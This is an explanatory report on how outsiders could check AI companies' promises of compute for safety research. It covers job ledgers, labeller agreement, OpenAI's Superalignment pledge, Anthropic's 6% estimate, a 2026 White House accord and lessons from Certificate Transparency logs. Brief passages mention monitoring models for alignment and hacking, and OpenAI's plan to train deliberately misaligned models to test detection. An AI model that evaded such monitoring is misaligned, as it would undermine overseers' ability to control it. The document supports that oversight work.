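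Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in 2023 that the company's best safety work had come from its most capable models. By that reasoning, a company could enter the training of a new flagship model in its ledger as safety work, since safety researchers will later study it. According to the forum report, only 13 of the 477 papers it could score, or 2.7%, needed frontier models for their central result. Another 33% benefited from more capable models but had also established the result on weaker ones. Among the most cited papers, 7.3% needed frontier models. These figures weaken the case for such an entry, but they count papers rather than compute, and a few papers that need a frontier model might use a great deal of compute. They also measure what safety research gains from capability, not the spillover from safety research to capability.

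### Whether labellers would agree

Labels are of little use if a second person would assign different ones. Job 48502 would probably get different labels under two written definitions of AI safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *How we define AI safety* covers research to ensure that AI systems perform their intended functions in real conditions with few harmful side effects. Training a chatbot on human feedback fits that definition well. Ren and colleagues would limit AI safety to research goals that measurements can separate from general capability. Job 48502 would probably not meet that definition, given their results for MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena.

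No study seems to have directly measured how often people agree about a project's purpose, and the closest figures concern other judgements. Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham (2024), in *AI on AI*, used a chatbot to label research papers as AI or not AI. A classifier trained on those labels was 82% accurate. Telling AI papers from other papers should be easier than telling safety work from capability work, because the vocabulary differs more.

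Anthropic had researchers score research proposals for quality. In 50 of 92 pairs of proposals, a second researcher had also scored both, and the two researchers preferred the same proposal 83% of the time. With so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be between about 70% and 90%.

A figure like 83% can be less impressive than it looks. Suppose two reviewers each label 90% of a safety pool's jobs "safety" and 10% "capability", but choose the jobs at random. They will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of jobs by luck alone. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

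kappa = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement by chance)

If reviewers agree 83% of the time and chance alone would produce 82% agreement, kappa is 0.01 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. When there are two equally likely answers, as in a choice between two proposals, chance agreement is 50% and the same 83% gives a kappa of 0.66. An operator that reports how often its reviewers agree should therefore also report how often they use each label.

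A ledger could include a third label, "mixed", for jobs that are hard to classify as either safety or capability work. Suppose reviewers agree that of 600,000 recorded chip-hours, 60,000 went to safety work and 90,000, including job 48502, went to mixed work. The safety share is then between 10% and 25%. If the operator had promised 20%, readers couldn't tell whether it had kept its promise, but they would know which jobs were in dispute.

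### What spillover costs in Gan's model

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to estimate how much it matters if some safety work also advances capability. In the model, an AI company running at full speed devotes 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. It reaches the most advanced AI in the model after 18 months, and the probability of a catastrophic loss of control is 75%. A regulator can move compute into safety research within two limits. In the main case, customers may lose services worth at most 11.5% of what they would have received during those 18 months, and no advance in capability may arrive more than a year late.

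The regulator has to fix the shares before knowing how safety research works. Gan considers 13 possibilities, including some in which safety research is unusually unproductive or danger continues after the 18 months. Three of the 13 include spillover, meaning that each unit of safety compute also does the work of 0.2 units of capability research.

For each possibility, Gan compares the regulator's rule with the best rule a fully informed regulator could have chosen. Regret is the difference in the probability of catastrophe between the two rules. The regulator picks the rule whose largest regret is smallest. If customers can use the freed compute as soon as capability research ends, that rule gives 50% to capability research, 14.5% to safety research and 35.5% to customers.

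This rule's regret rounds to zero in the ten possibilities without spillover, but reaches 5.90 percentage points with spillover. If the regulator could find out in advance whether spillover existed, the worst regret would fall to zero. Finding out whether safety research was unproductive would leave the worst regret at 5.90 points.

Most of those 5.90 points come from a missed chance to do more safety research rather than from faster capability research. Under the chosen rule, spillover speeds up capability research by about 2%, which in the worst case raises the probability of catastrophe from 35.2% to 36.2%. But spillover also brings the finish forward, so customers get extra compute sooner and lose less to the safety share than expected. A regulator who knew this would raise the safety share, which would reduce the probability to about 30.3%. A regulator who didn't know about the spillover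 couldn't risk the larger share, because without spillover customers would lose more than the limit allows.

All these figures follow from assumptions. Nobody has measured the 0.2, the 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the 13 possibilities. The model also assumes that the regulator gets perfect information about spillover at no cost, whereas the benchmark studies suggest this information would be expensive and uncertain. The model makes a good case for trying to measure spillover, but it can't be used to estimate how large spillover is.

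A more accurate ledger would not solve the problem either, because in Gan's spillover cases the regulator already knows how much compute goes to each use. An auditor would also need to know how much the safety work advances capability, and companies are far from keeping such records. Anthropic's estimate of its own safety share, for example, relies on best-effort labels from a single week.

### Rules that depend less on judging purpose

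An operator could avoid some arguments about purpose by allowing only a short list of jobs. A funder drawing up the list might begin with *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which the Singapore AI Safety Institute published after an international meeting that May. But it describes research problems, so the funder would still have to translate them into jobs that an auditor can recognise. The list would also need regular updates, as the 2026 edition had to revise the 2025 one to account for the spread of AI agents and growing misuse.

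A very narrow list might allow only tests of existing models that leave their weights unchanged. It would allow job 48213, the test of refusals, but not job 48502. An auditor could check compliance with the methods already described, but the rule would exclude any research that trains a model to be safer.

The funder could widen the list to include training that uses only dangerous requests. The team would then have to drop its 40,000 ordinary comparisons, which produce most of the gain in programming. But the trade-off Desai and colleagues found suggests that a model trained only to refuse would start refusing harmless requests too. The ordinary comparisons help prevent that, so the safety team has a good reason to want the same data as the product team. The funder might do better to allow the full run and require the team to keep the weights out of products. The team could still apply what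 it learned to its next product, but the company couldn't ship the trained model itself.

Reviewing projects before they start makes it easier to set such conditions. CAIS already approves projects in advance, and its rules would probably exclude job 48502 as described. Reviewers can ask for details that job entries don't contain, such as who will receive the weights, why the team needs each dataset and which result would count as failure. If the operator publishes a fingerprint of the answers before the run, as medical researchers register trials, the team can't rewrite its aims afterwards. One review can also cover a project's hundreds of jobs, and an auditor can later replay a sample to check whether the jobs match the approved plan.

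If two reviewers agreed 83% of the time, they would still disagree about roughly 10 projects in every 60, and those would need a third opinion. For a company's own chips, the larger problem is that employees would be reviewing their colleagues. Outside reviewers would need access to plans that the company may want to keep secret.

A funder could also require the team to publish its results. For job 48502, readers could then compare the model before and after the run. They would need the programming scores as well as the refusal rates, because a team that published only the rise in refusals from 70% to 90% would hide the spillover. The funder should also fix the benchmarks and scoring formulas in advance, because a different formula can easily change the conclusion. Published results come too late to stop a job, but they can affect whether the team gets more chip-hours next year.

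An auditor can check a limit on job size by counting chips and hours, without judging what the job is for. At the rate used earlier for the example cluster, job 48502 performs about 8.8 × 10²¹ operations, less than a thousandth of the 10²⁵ in the earlier treaty example. A pool that capped every job at 10²² operations would accept job 48502 from either team. The cap would support the claim that no single job there trained a very large new model, provided the operator also added up related jobs so that nobody could split a big run into small ones.

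The Institute for Progress proposes risk thresholds for automated research. These may suit regulators, who mainly want to prevent the most dangerous work, but they are less useful for checking a promise about safety research. A company could stay under every threshold and still use its entire safety share on runs for its product team, like job 48502.

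## What case reports show about promises of compute for safety

In 2023 a leading AI company publicly promised part of its compute to safety research. The promise failed within a year, before anyone disputed the purpose of individual jobs like 48502. The company never told its safety team exactly how much compute it was due, and outsiders couldn't see how much the team received.

### OpenAI's 20%

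On July 5, 2023, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a team called Superalignment to look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than humans. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. They aimed to solve the main technical problems within four years.

OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), states its compute promise in two ways. In the opening lines, OpenAI introduces the team and says it is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later, it dedicates the same 20%, over four years, "to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It calls the new team its chief bet on that problem but expects many other teams to contribute.

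Anyone checking the promise would need to know whether OpenAI promised the compute to the team or for any work on the problem. If it was for the team, a reader of a job ledger could add up the team's jobs. Otherwise, other teams' jobs count as well, and someone has to decide which of them qualify.

The wording became looser as people repeated it. The Center for AI Safety told its newsletter readers that the team was "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute", omitting the words "secured to date". The South China Morning Post wrote of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include chips it had yet to buy. Even Leike said that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

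The missing words make a large difference when a company is growing. Suppose a company had secured 1,000 chips by July 2023 and had 4,000 a year later. A fifth of its compute would be 200 chips based on the first total and 800 based on the second. According to Gan, Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure also quadrupled in a year, from $1.39 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026. "Secured" is vague too, because it could cover chips ordered but not yet received.

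In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the team, which still had about 25 members. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported for the business magazine Fortune that the team had never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. His sources were about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work.

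One of them told Kahn that OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. For a company with 1,000 chips, which supply 8.76 million chip-hours a year, these would work out as follows:

| Meaning of "20% over four years" | Chip-hours due in the first year | Chip-hours due over four years |
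|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 1,752,000 | 7,008,000 |
| 5% every year | 438,000 | 1,752,000 |
| 1% a year for three years, then 17% | 87,600 | 1,752,000 |

If the team received 262,800 chip-hours in the first year, or 3% of the total, OpenAI would have fallen far short of 20% a year and somewhat short of 5%, but it would have given the team three times what the back-loaded schedule required. Kahn's sources therefore give good evidence that OpenAI did not provide 20% a year, and much weaker evidence about the other two schedules. The sources also described only one team's compute. OpenAI could argue that other teams' work counts and that it has until July 2027 to make up the difference, though that would be a strange defence after it disbanded the team it had called its chief bet.

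OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment, but Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied publicly to Leike. In the passages Kahn quotes, they thanked him and called for rigorous testing of new models but gave no compute figures.

### Requests that never became jobs

An accurate ledger would have shown how many chip-hours the Superalignment team used each month, but not why the team used so few. A team's job entries would look the same whether managers refused it chips or it had few experiments ready.

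According to Kahn's sources, OpenAI managers reviewed each team's compute budget every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra chips, known as "flex" compute, but senior managers routinely rejected the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and other executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati responded to Kahn.

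A scheduler has no record of a manager refusing chips in a conversation, so the ledger would need a separate entry for each request, with the date, the team, the chips and hours requested, the amount granted and the person who decided. If a team asked on day 3 for 200 chips for ten days, or 48,000 chip-hours, and a manager refused on day 5, readers could tell from the entry that the team had work waiting.

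Request entries would be easy to abuse if nobody checked them. A team could inflate its requests to make its managers look stingy, and a team that expects a refusal might stop asking. Attaching a short research plan to each request and publishing the plan's fingerprint would help, because an auditor could later ask whether the team had been ready to use the chips.

Dated requests could also have cleared up a disagreement among Kahn's sources. Five of them said the team's access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman, who soon returned. Another said the problems had existed from the start. These accounts could both be partly true, and a monthly series of requests and grants would have shown how much access changed in November.

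The record would also have spared these people some risk. They spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. Under OpenAI's departure agreements, former employees could lose their shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he hadn't known about that provision and that the company had never enforced it. Still, outsiders should not have to depend on people with such fears to find out how many chips a team received.

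### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic has published an estimate of its safety compute, which is unusual, though an estimate is not a promise. In September 2026 it released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers the automation of its research, the oversight of its AI agents and the allocation of its compute. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported for Reuters that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. The share was 12% for research done by AI itself. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the estimate covers July 13 to 20.

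Anthropic called the figures conservative because when compute advanced safety and capability equally, it counted that compute as capability work. The effect of that choice depends on how much mixed work there is. If the 1,000 chips in the running example did only research for a week, they would supply 168,000 chip-hours, and a 6% safety share would be 10,080 chip-hours. If the week's capability work included job 48502, the training run on human feedback, relabelling its 6,144 chip-hours as safety work would raise the safety share to 9.7%.

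A single week is also a small sample. If another job the size of 48213 had replaced some capability work that week, the safety share would have been 7.8%. Anthropic has far more chips, so one small job would hardly affect its figure. But a large training run can occupy much of a company's research compute for weeks, and the safety share could change a lot when the run ends.

The labels behind the estimate are rough. Anthropic's registration statement, the document a company files with the US financial regulator before selling shares to the public, helps explain why. As Gan quotes it, Anthropic treats its compute as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use, and assesses it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Anthropic's schedulers probably still record each job, but not its purpose.

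Anthropic plans to publish the measurements regularly and to give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. Both steps could make the estimate more useful. The evaluators would monitor figures such as the compute shares. If they could also choose past weeks at random and relabel a sample of the jobs, Anthropic couldn't prepare a favourable week. Publishing the chip-hours and labels in a ledger would let outsiders repeat the calculation with their own way of counting mixed work.

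### What the 6% is a percentage of

Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute, not of all compute. If research takes half of the company's capacity in the running example, it uses 360,000 of the 720,000 chip-hours in a month. Safety work then gets 6% of that, or 21,600 chip-hours, which is 3% of the company's total capacity.

Dividing the same 21,600 chip-hours by a different total gives a different percentage. In the table below, 600,000 chip-hours of the capacity went to recorded jobs, and the company had only 250 chips a year earlier.

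| Denominator | Chip-hours in a month | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity a year earlier | 180,000 | 12% |
| Research compute | 360,000 | 6% |
| All recorded jobs | 600,000 | 3.6% |
| All current capacity | 720,000 | 3% |

A company that had promised "5% of compute" could claim success using either of the first two rows, and a critic could accuse it of failure using either of the last two, even if both accepted every entry in the ledger. OpenAI's phrase "secured to date" refers to a past total, as in the top row, which makes a promise easier to keep as the company grows.

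This confusion has already affected reporting on Anthropic. Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported that 6% to 12% of the company's "computing resources" went toward safety monitoring. The figure was actually a share of research compute, and it covered other safety work as well as monitoring.

The difference could be hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. If the July week was typical and all compute cost the same, a 6% share would be about $537 million. If research took only half of the spending, the true figure would be about $268 million.

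Nobody outside Anthropic knows the exact research share. Gan cites an estimate that research and development took about 60% of the company's compute spending in 2025, which would make the 6% for safety about 3.6% of the total. Gan calculates from the registration statement that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of compute spending in the first half of 2026. The other 73% or more includes free users and internal use as well as research. If research accounted for exactly 73%, safety's share of the total would be about 4.4%.

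The best denominator depends on what the reader wants to know. A share of research compute shows the balance between safety and capability work, but it can rise without any extra safety work. Suppose the company in the example moves 144,000 chip-hours from capability research to customers. Total research compute falls to 216,000 chip-hours, and safety's unchanged 21,600 becomes 10% of the total. Someone who wanted slower capability research might welcome the move, but a funder who wanted more safety experiments would have gained nothing. A ledger should therefore report chip-hours alongside any percentage.

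Even the number of chip-hours is weak evidence of whether safety researchers have enough compute. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training the most advanced models, so safety's share of compute doesn't measure the company's whole safety effort. That is reasonable, but one of Kahn's sources said a lack of compute had held back the Superalignment team's more ambitious ideas. A 6% share would look much better if managers had granted every safety request than if they had refused half of them.

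### The White House accord

The latest agreement between leading AI companies and the US government doesn't promise safety research any compute. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its main clauses. Each company agrees to four layers of control:

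1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

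Gan points out that the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research and doesn't specify whether the chips for it should be taken from customers or from capability research. A company could therefore comply in full without running any safety experiments beyond its monitoring and tests. A public ledger could show that no such experiments were run, but this wouldn't be a breach of the accord.

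A ledger might still help the auditors with the first layer. Suppose a company's own rules require a test for dangerous capabilities within a day of every large training run. After job 48502 finishes, an auditor could look for an entry that records the test. The auditor could ask specifically about a missing entry and use a replay to check a doubtful one.

The accord contains no such rule. The auditors assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", so the result depends heavily on what the company intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text doesn't establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method, though the companies agree to meet regularly to develop standards. Two companies could both pass their audits with very different amounts of monitoring. The reporting clause sends the auditors' findings to the board committee and doesn't mention the public.

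The accord could also make promises about research compute harder to interpret. Monitoring uses chips, and a company might count that use towards a pledge of compute for "safety". The monitoring would be worthwhile, but the company might have done it without the pledge. A funder who wants new research should state whether routine monitoring counts.

### A promise that readers could check

A company that wanted outsiders to check its promise could word it like this:

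> In every calendar quarter from January 2027 to December 2030, we will use at least 10% of the chip-hours on all chips we own or rent for research projects that outside reviewers have approved as safety work. Mixed projects and routine monitoring will not count.

With 1,000 chips, a 90-day quarter has 2,160,000 chip-hours, so the company would owe 10% of that, or 216,000. If the ledger recorded only 150,000 for approved projects, anyone could see that the company was 66,000 chip-hours short that quarter. The company couldn't postpone the compute until 2030 or calculate the share from an old total. Readers would still need independent evidence of the number of chips and the accuracy of the entries.

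If a company promises to *use* 10% of compute for safety, a team short of good experiments might run pointless jobs at the end of a quarter to meet the target. The company could instead promise to make 10% *available*, and keep that promise by granting every reasonable request from approved projects up to that limit. Readers of the ledger would then need the request entries more than the job entries, and an outsider would have to rule on refusals that the company defended as reasonable.

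The reviewers would have the hardest decisions. In 2023, OpenAI planned to build a roughly human-level "automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of compute to expand its work. Training it could count as safety work under OpenAI's broader wording, but a system that can do alignment research might well be able to do capability research too. OpenAI also planned to train misaligned models deliberately, to test whether its methods could detect them. Out of context, the ledger entry for such a run might look like evidence of misconduct. The reviewers would have to decide on both projects before the first job started, and publish their reasons.

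## What the records of other shared infrastructure show

Nobody has run a public job ledger long enough to show how one fails. The closest system with a long history is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. It uses the hash trees described earlier, and outsiders have been reading its logs since 2013. Public computing programmes, which lend chips to researchers, also have some experience checking what people want the chips for.

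### The breach behind the certificate logs

A certificate is a signed file that lets a browser confirm it has reached the real google.com. Companies called certificate authorities issue these files and are supposed to check first that the applicant controls the website's name. A browser accepts certificates from every authority on its list, so one careless authority can endanger any website.

In July 2011 an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, according to Certificate Transparency's *Our Story*. The certificates could be used to intercept web traffic from Iran. Laurie writes in *Certificate Transparency* that one for google.com was in use there by late August, more than a month after DigiNotar learned of the breach. DigiNotar had no complete record of the false certificates, so no one may ever know how many there were.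 It went bankrupt that September.

Two Google engineers proposed a remedy two months later. Laurie and Langley (2011), in *Certificate Authority Transparency and Auditability*, wanted to make it very difficult for an authority to issue a certificate without the knowledge of the website's owner. The system now works roughly like this:

1. The authority sends a preliminary version of the certificate to several public logs, which independent organisations run.
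2. Each log returns a signed and dated receipt, which promises that the entry will appear in the log.
3. The authority puts the receipts into the finished certificate.
4. When someone visits the website, the browser checks the receipts and refuses to connect if there are too few.
5. The website's owner, or a monitoring service, searches the logs for certificates the owner never requested.

The certificate authority writes the log entry, and someone with a direct interest in the website reads it. ImperialViolet's *Certificate Transparency* (2011) already describes this division, with browsers checking the proofs and website owners watching the logs.

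### How Google caught Symantec

On September 14, 2015, a certificate authority owned by Symantec, an American security company, issued a preliminary certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Four days later, Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) reported in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* that Google had found the entry in the public logs and blocked the certificate, which was valid for only one day. Symantec had apparently created it during an internal test.

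Google was lucky that Symantec's test used an "extended validation" certificate, a premium kind, because Chrome required logging only for those at the time. If Symantec had used an ordinary certificate, there might have been no log entry to find.

Symantec investigated and reported 23 test certificates issued without the owners' knowledge, covering five organisations. Google then used the public logs to find several more with "a few minutes of work" (Sleevi, 2015, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*). After a second audit, Symantec added 164 certificates for 76 website names and 2,458 for names nobody had ever registered. Its first count had therefore included less than 1% of the eventual 2,645.

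The Symantec case should worry anyone who plans to let an operator investigate its own ledger. Suppose an auditor discovers that job 48213 was really product work, and a week later the company says it has investigated and found 22 similar jobs. That case suggests treating the total of 23 as a minimum, so the auditor should draw a fresh sample from the whole ledger before accepting any count from the company.

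The consequences for Symantec came in stages:

- In October 2015 Google demanded an explanation of the certificates Symantec had missed, and an outside security audit. It also required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016.
- In January 2017 someone drew attention to more questionable certificates on a public Mozilla forum. The investigation revealed that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time about security weaknesses there.
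- By the end of July 2017, after a long public debate, Google's Chrome team had settled on a plan to stop trusting Symantec's certificates. Symantec decided to sell the business to DigiCert, another authority.
- Chrome 66 dropped the older certificates in April 2018, and Google scheduled the removal of the rest for Chrome 70 that October.

According to Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), the slow schedule gave websites time to replace their certificates. More than three years passed between the google.com certificate and the last stage of Chrome's plan. A funder that discovers false ledger entries could face a similar delay if dozens of innocent research groups depend on the same cluster.

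### Who can recognise a false entry

The google.com certificate stood out because Google could compare the public entry with what it knew it had ordered. Google didn't need access to Symantec's computers or an opinion about Symantec's motives.

No outsider has comparable knowledge of a job's purpose. If job 48213 was really training a coding model, the people who know are the user, perhaps a few colleagues, and the manager who approved the chips, and all of them may have reasons to keep quiet. A funder sees a plausible name, "refusal-test-3", and has no information of its own to check it against. This is the main reason to expect a job ledger to catch less than Certificate Transparency does, even if both use the same mathematics.

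A job ledger could use the same method to catch a narrower kind of lie. Suppose the operator of a shared pool records 48,000 chip-hours of product work under a university group's safety project. The group's leader knows which jobs the group submitted and could spot the extra ones, just as Google spotted the certificate. The ledger would have to notify each project's leader of jobs recorded under the project and let the leader dispute them publicly. This could work well on a pool like CAIS's, where the users don't work for the operator, but it would do little inside a company, where the project's leader and the operator have the same employer.

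The method also fails when an entry names nobody who could object. About 93% of the certificates Symantec eventually reported were for unregistered names, so no owner was watching for them. In a job ledger, an operator could similarly invent a safety project and record any job under it without anyone complaining. One defence would be to require every project to have a contact outside the company who has seen its research plan.

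Insiders can use public logs too. In 2016 Facebook announced that the certificate logs had helped it detect a violation of its internal policy. A company's board might similarly use a job ledger to find out whether managers were diverting the safety allocation to other work. Unlike outsiders, the board would at least have access to the company's plans and staff.

### Entries that nobody noticed

An entry can sit in a public log for a long time before anyone acts on it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for the internet address 1.1.1.1 without permission. The address belongs to Cloudflare, an American internet company, and is used for its service that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. Fina logged the certificates, but Cloudflare acted only in September 2025, after other people noticed them.

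Cloudflare runs certificate logs and offers its customers alerts about suspicious certificates. Yet, as Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) admits, it failed to monitor its own address for three reasons:

- Its alert system didn't cover certificates for numerical addresses, only those for names.
- It had so many names and certificates that staff couldn't review all the alerts by hand, and it hadn't built adequate filters.
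- Because the alerts were so noisy, it hadn't switched them on for all its names.

Cloudflare also missed the first warnings from outside. Someone posted about the certificates on a discussion site on September 1, and Cloudflare's staff misjudged two reports sent through its official channel over the next two days. A message to a public mailing list reached the right team on September 3. Fina revoked the last three of the twelve certificates the next morning. It had revoked the other nine earlier, some within minutes of issuing them, and Cloudflare had noticed neither the certificates nor their revocation.

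A job ledger could easily run into the same trouble with alerts. On a cluster with 10,000 jobs a month and 60 projects, each project leader would receive an average of 167 notices a month and might soon stop reading them. Limiting notices to jobs above 1,000 chip-hours would make them more manageable. If the recorded jobs total 600,000 chip-hours, at most 600 of them can be that large, an average of no more than ten per project. The leaders could review the smaller jobs as a monthly total, so that someone who split a large job into pieces wouldn't escape attention.

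The case also shows that a certificate log reveals little about why certificates were issued. Fina said it had been testing its system and had entered the wrong address. It also said it had destroyed the secret keys that an impostor would need to use the certificates. Cloudflare found no evidence of an attack but could not verify that the keys had been destroyed. Symantec, too, had described its certificates as tests. Both explanations may well be true, but the logs could show only that the certificates existed, when they appeared, and who had issued them.

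### Why authorities write to the logs

Certificate authorities have a strong reason to log their certificates, because most browsers reject unlogged ones. Chrome has required logging for all public certificates issued after April 30, 2018, and Apple for those issued after October 15 of that year. Firefox began requiring it on desktop computers in February 2025 (Keeler, 2025, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*).

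Google's current *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* normally requires receipts from two logs for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days, and from three for a longer-lasting one. At least two of the logs must have different operators, so a certificate authority can't meet the requirement with receipts from a single friendly organisation. If the receipts are missing, the website's visitors get an error message. The authority's customers would complain within hours, which probably gives it a stronger reason to comply than any fine would.

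The incentive to log certificates applies only where software checks for receipts. Most programs that use Cloudflare's lookup service don't check, so Fina's certificates could have worked there without appearing in any log, which is why Cloudflare calls the detection lucky. This gap may be closing. DigiCert announced that from June 2026 it would log every public certificate it issues, including test certificates, and cited Chrome's rules for certificate authorities.

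Completeness is much harder to enforce for jobs than for certificates. A certificate is useful only if other people's software, such as a visitor's browser, accepts it, whereas a company can use a job's results as soon as the chips have run it. An operator could set its scheduler to reject jobs without receipts from two outside logs, but it could also switch that rule off.

Outsiders can choose which jobs to count towards a company's promise. Suppose a company has promised 216,000 chip-hours of safety work a quarter, and a funder counts only jobs with receipts dated before the job began. The company then loses credit for every safety job it fails to log, much as a certificate authority loses customers over an unlogged certificate. The same rule is useless for a promise to do no capability work, because a company that breaks this promise benefits from leaving the job out of the ledger. A ledger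 with receipts is therefore far better for enforcing a promised minimum than a promised ban.

Receipts would also make it harder to backdate entries. The certificate logs helped to show that WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, had backdated certificates, and browsers later stopped trusting it. A company that was short of safety work at the end of a quarter might be tempted to add backdated entries to a job ledger. If each entry needed receipts from two outside organisations, the company would have to persuade both to backdate their receipts.

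Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) allows Google to punish an authority by removing it from Chrome's list or by limiting which of its certificates Chrome accepts. Google can also set a cut-off date, after which Chrome rejects new certificates from that authority but accepts older ones until they expire. Chrome uses the dates on the receipts to tell which certificates are new. A funder could similarly count a company's old entries but refuse new ones until the company had fixed a problem.

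### When the logs themselves failed

Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 log failures between 2016 and 2025 and classes 16 of them as fatal. The table shows what each kind of failure would mean for a job ledger.

| Failure of a certificate log | Cases | Equivalent in a job ledger |
|---|---|---|
| The log issued a receipt but never added the entry | 6 | A user holds a receipt for a job that isn't in the ledger |
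| The log added entries after the deadline | 5 | The ledger is temporarily incomplete |
| The log was unavailable for several days | 5 | Readers can't check anything |
| The log signed conflicting roots | 4 | Two readers may have different ledgers |
| Data loss, an inconsistent entry, or a compromised key | 3 (one each) | Entries disappear or change, or someone else can sign for the operator |

Only one of the 23 failures resulted from a security breach. Most came from problems with software design, databases or configuration. Ayer observes that the designers added the proofs to catch malicious logs, but the failures have mostly been accidental.

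Izenpe, a Spanish authority that ran a log, used one key for both its real log and a test version, and so accidentally produced two conflicting histories signed with the same key. An operator that kept one ledger for funders and another for investors would be doing this on purpose. Izenpe eventually lost its status as a log operator, even though its mistake was honest.

A strict response like that makes sense because accidents and fraud can look the same to outsiders. But it would be hard to apply to a company's job ledger. Browsers can drop one certificate log and use others, while a company's ledger may be the only record of its jobs. A company that has made a promise also has more to gain from passing off a deliberate failure as an accident than the operator of a certificate log, who usually has no stake in which certificates it contains. A low rate of deliberate failures among certificate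 logs is therefore weak evidence that companies would keep job ledgers as honestly.

Hash trees can also make a tiny fault permanent. In June 2021, Google's monitoring found that one bit had flipped in the hash of one of the more than 65 million entries in Yeti2022, a DigiCert log. Chrome retired the log. O'Brien (2021) explained in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* that DigiCert couldn't repair it because someone would have had to find an entry that produced the damaged hash, which is currently considered infeasible.

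Web users didn't notice. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (agwa.name, 2021) predicted no effect on them or on websites, because each certificate carries receipts from more than one log. Chrome retired another DigiCert log, Yeti 2025, after unrecoverable errors in July 2025. Receipts from before the cut-off still counted if the certificate also had one from a log still in good standing. *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* (Ibarra Lopez, 2025) said that most website operators needed to do nothing. A job ledger would be similarly robust if two outside organisations each logged every entry.

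Recent failures have involved access as much as proofs. In March 2026, a log run by the authority Sectigo returned large numbers of errors for almost 16 hours after its servers overloaded and crashed. Sectigo learned of the problem from the Chrome team, according to Stradling (2026), in *Elephant2026h1 outage yesterday (2026-03-24)*. A week later, the operator of a monitoring service told Sectigo that it could no longer retrieve some of the entries. The cause was a damaged database index, which took nearly 23 hours to rebuild, according to Stradling (2026), in *Elephant2026h1 index corruption and repair*. The new index showed signs of damage within two weeks, and the errors stopped only after Sectigo moved the log to different hardware.

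Any rule that jobs need receipts has to specify what happens when the logs are down. If the scheduler blocks new jobs, the example cluster could lose up to 16,000 chip-hours of research in a 16-hour outage. If the rule lapses during outages, an operator could wait for one to run work that it wants to keep out of the ledger. To keep the web working, Chrome stops requiring receipts if it hasn't obtained an up-to-date list of logs for 70 days. A sensible compromise for a job ledger might be to let jobs run during an outage but count them only after an outside auditor has replayed a sample.

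Job ledgers would have the advantage of being smaller than certificate logs. Sectigo's log had at least 228 million entries. SSLMate, Ayer's company, stores the contents of every certificate log in a 51-terabyte database, according to agwa.name. A ledger that recorded 10,000 jobs a month at 2 kilobytes each would grow by 20 megabytes a month, so any interested reader could keep a full copy on a laptop.

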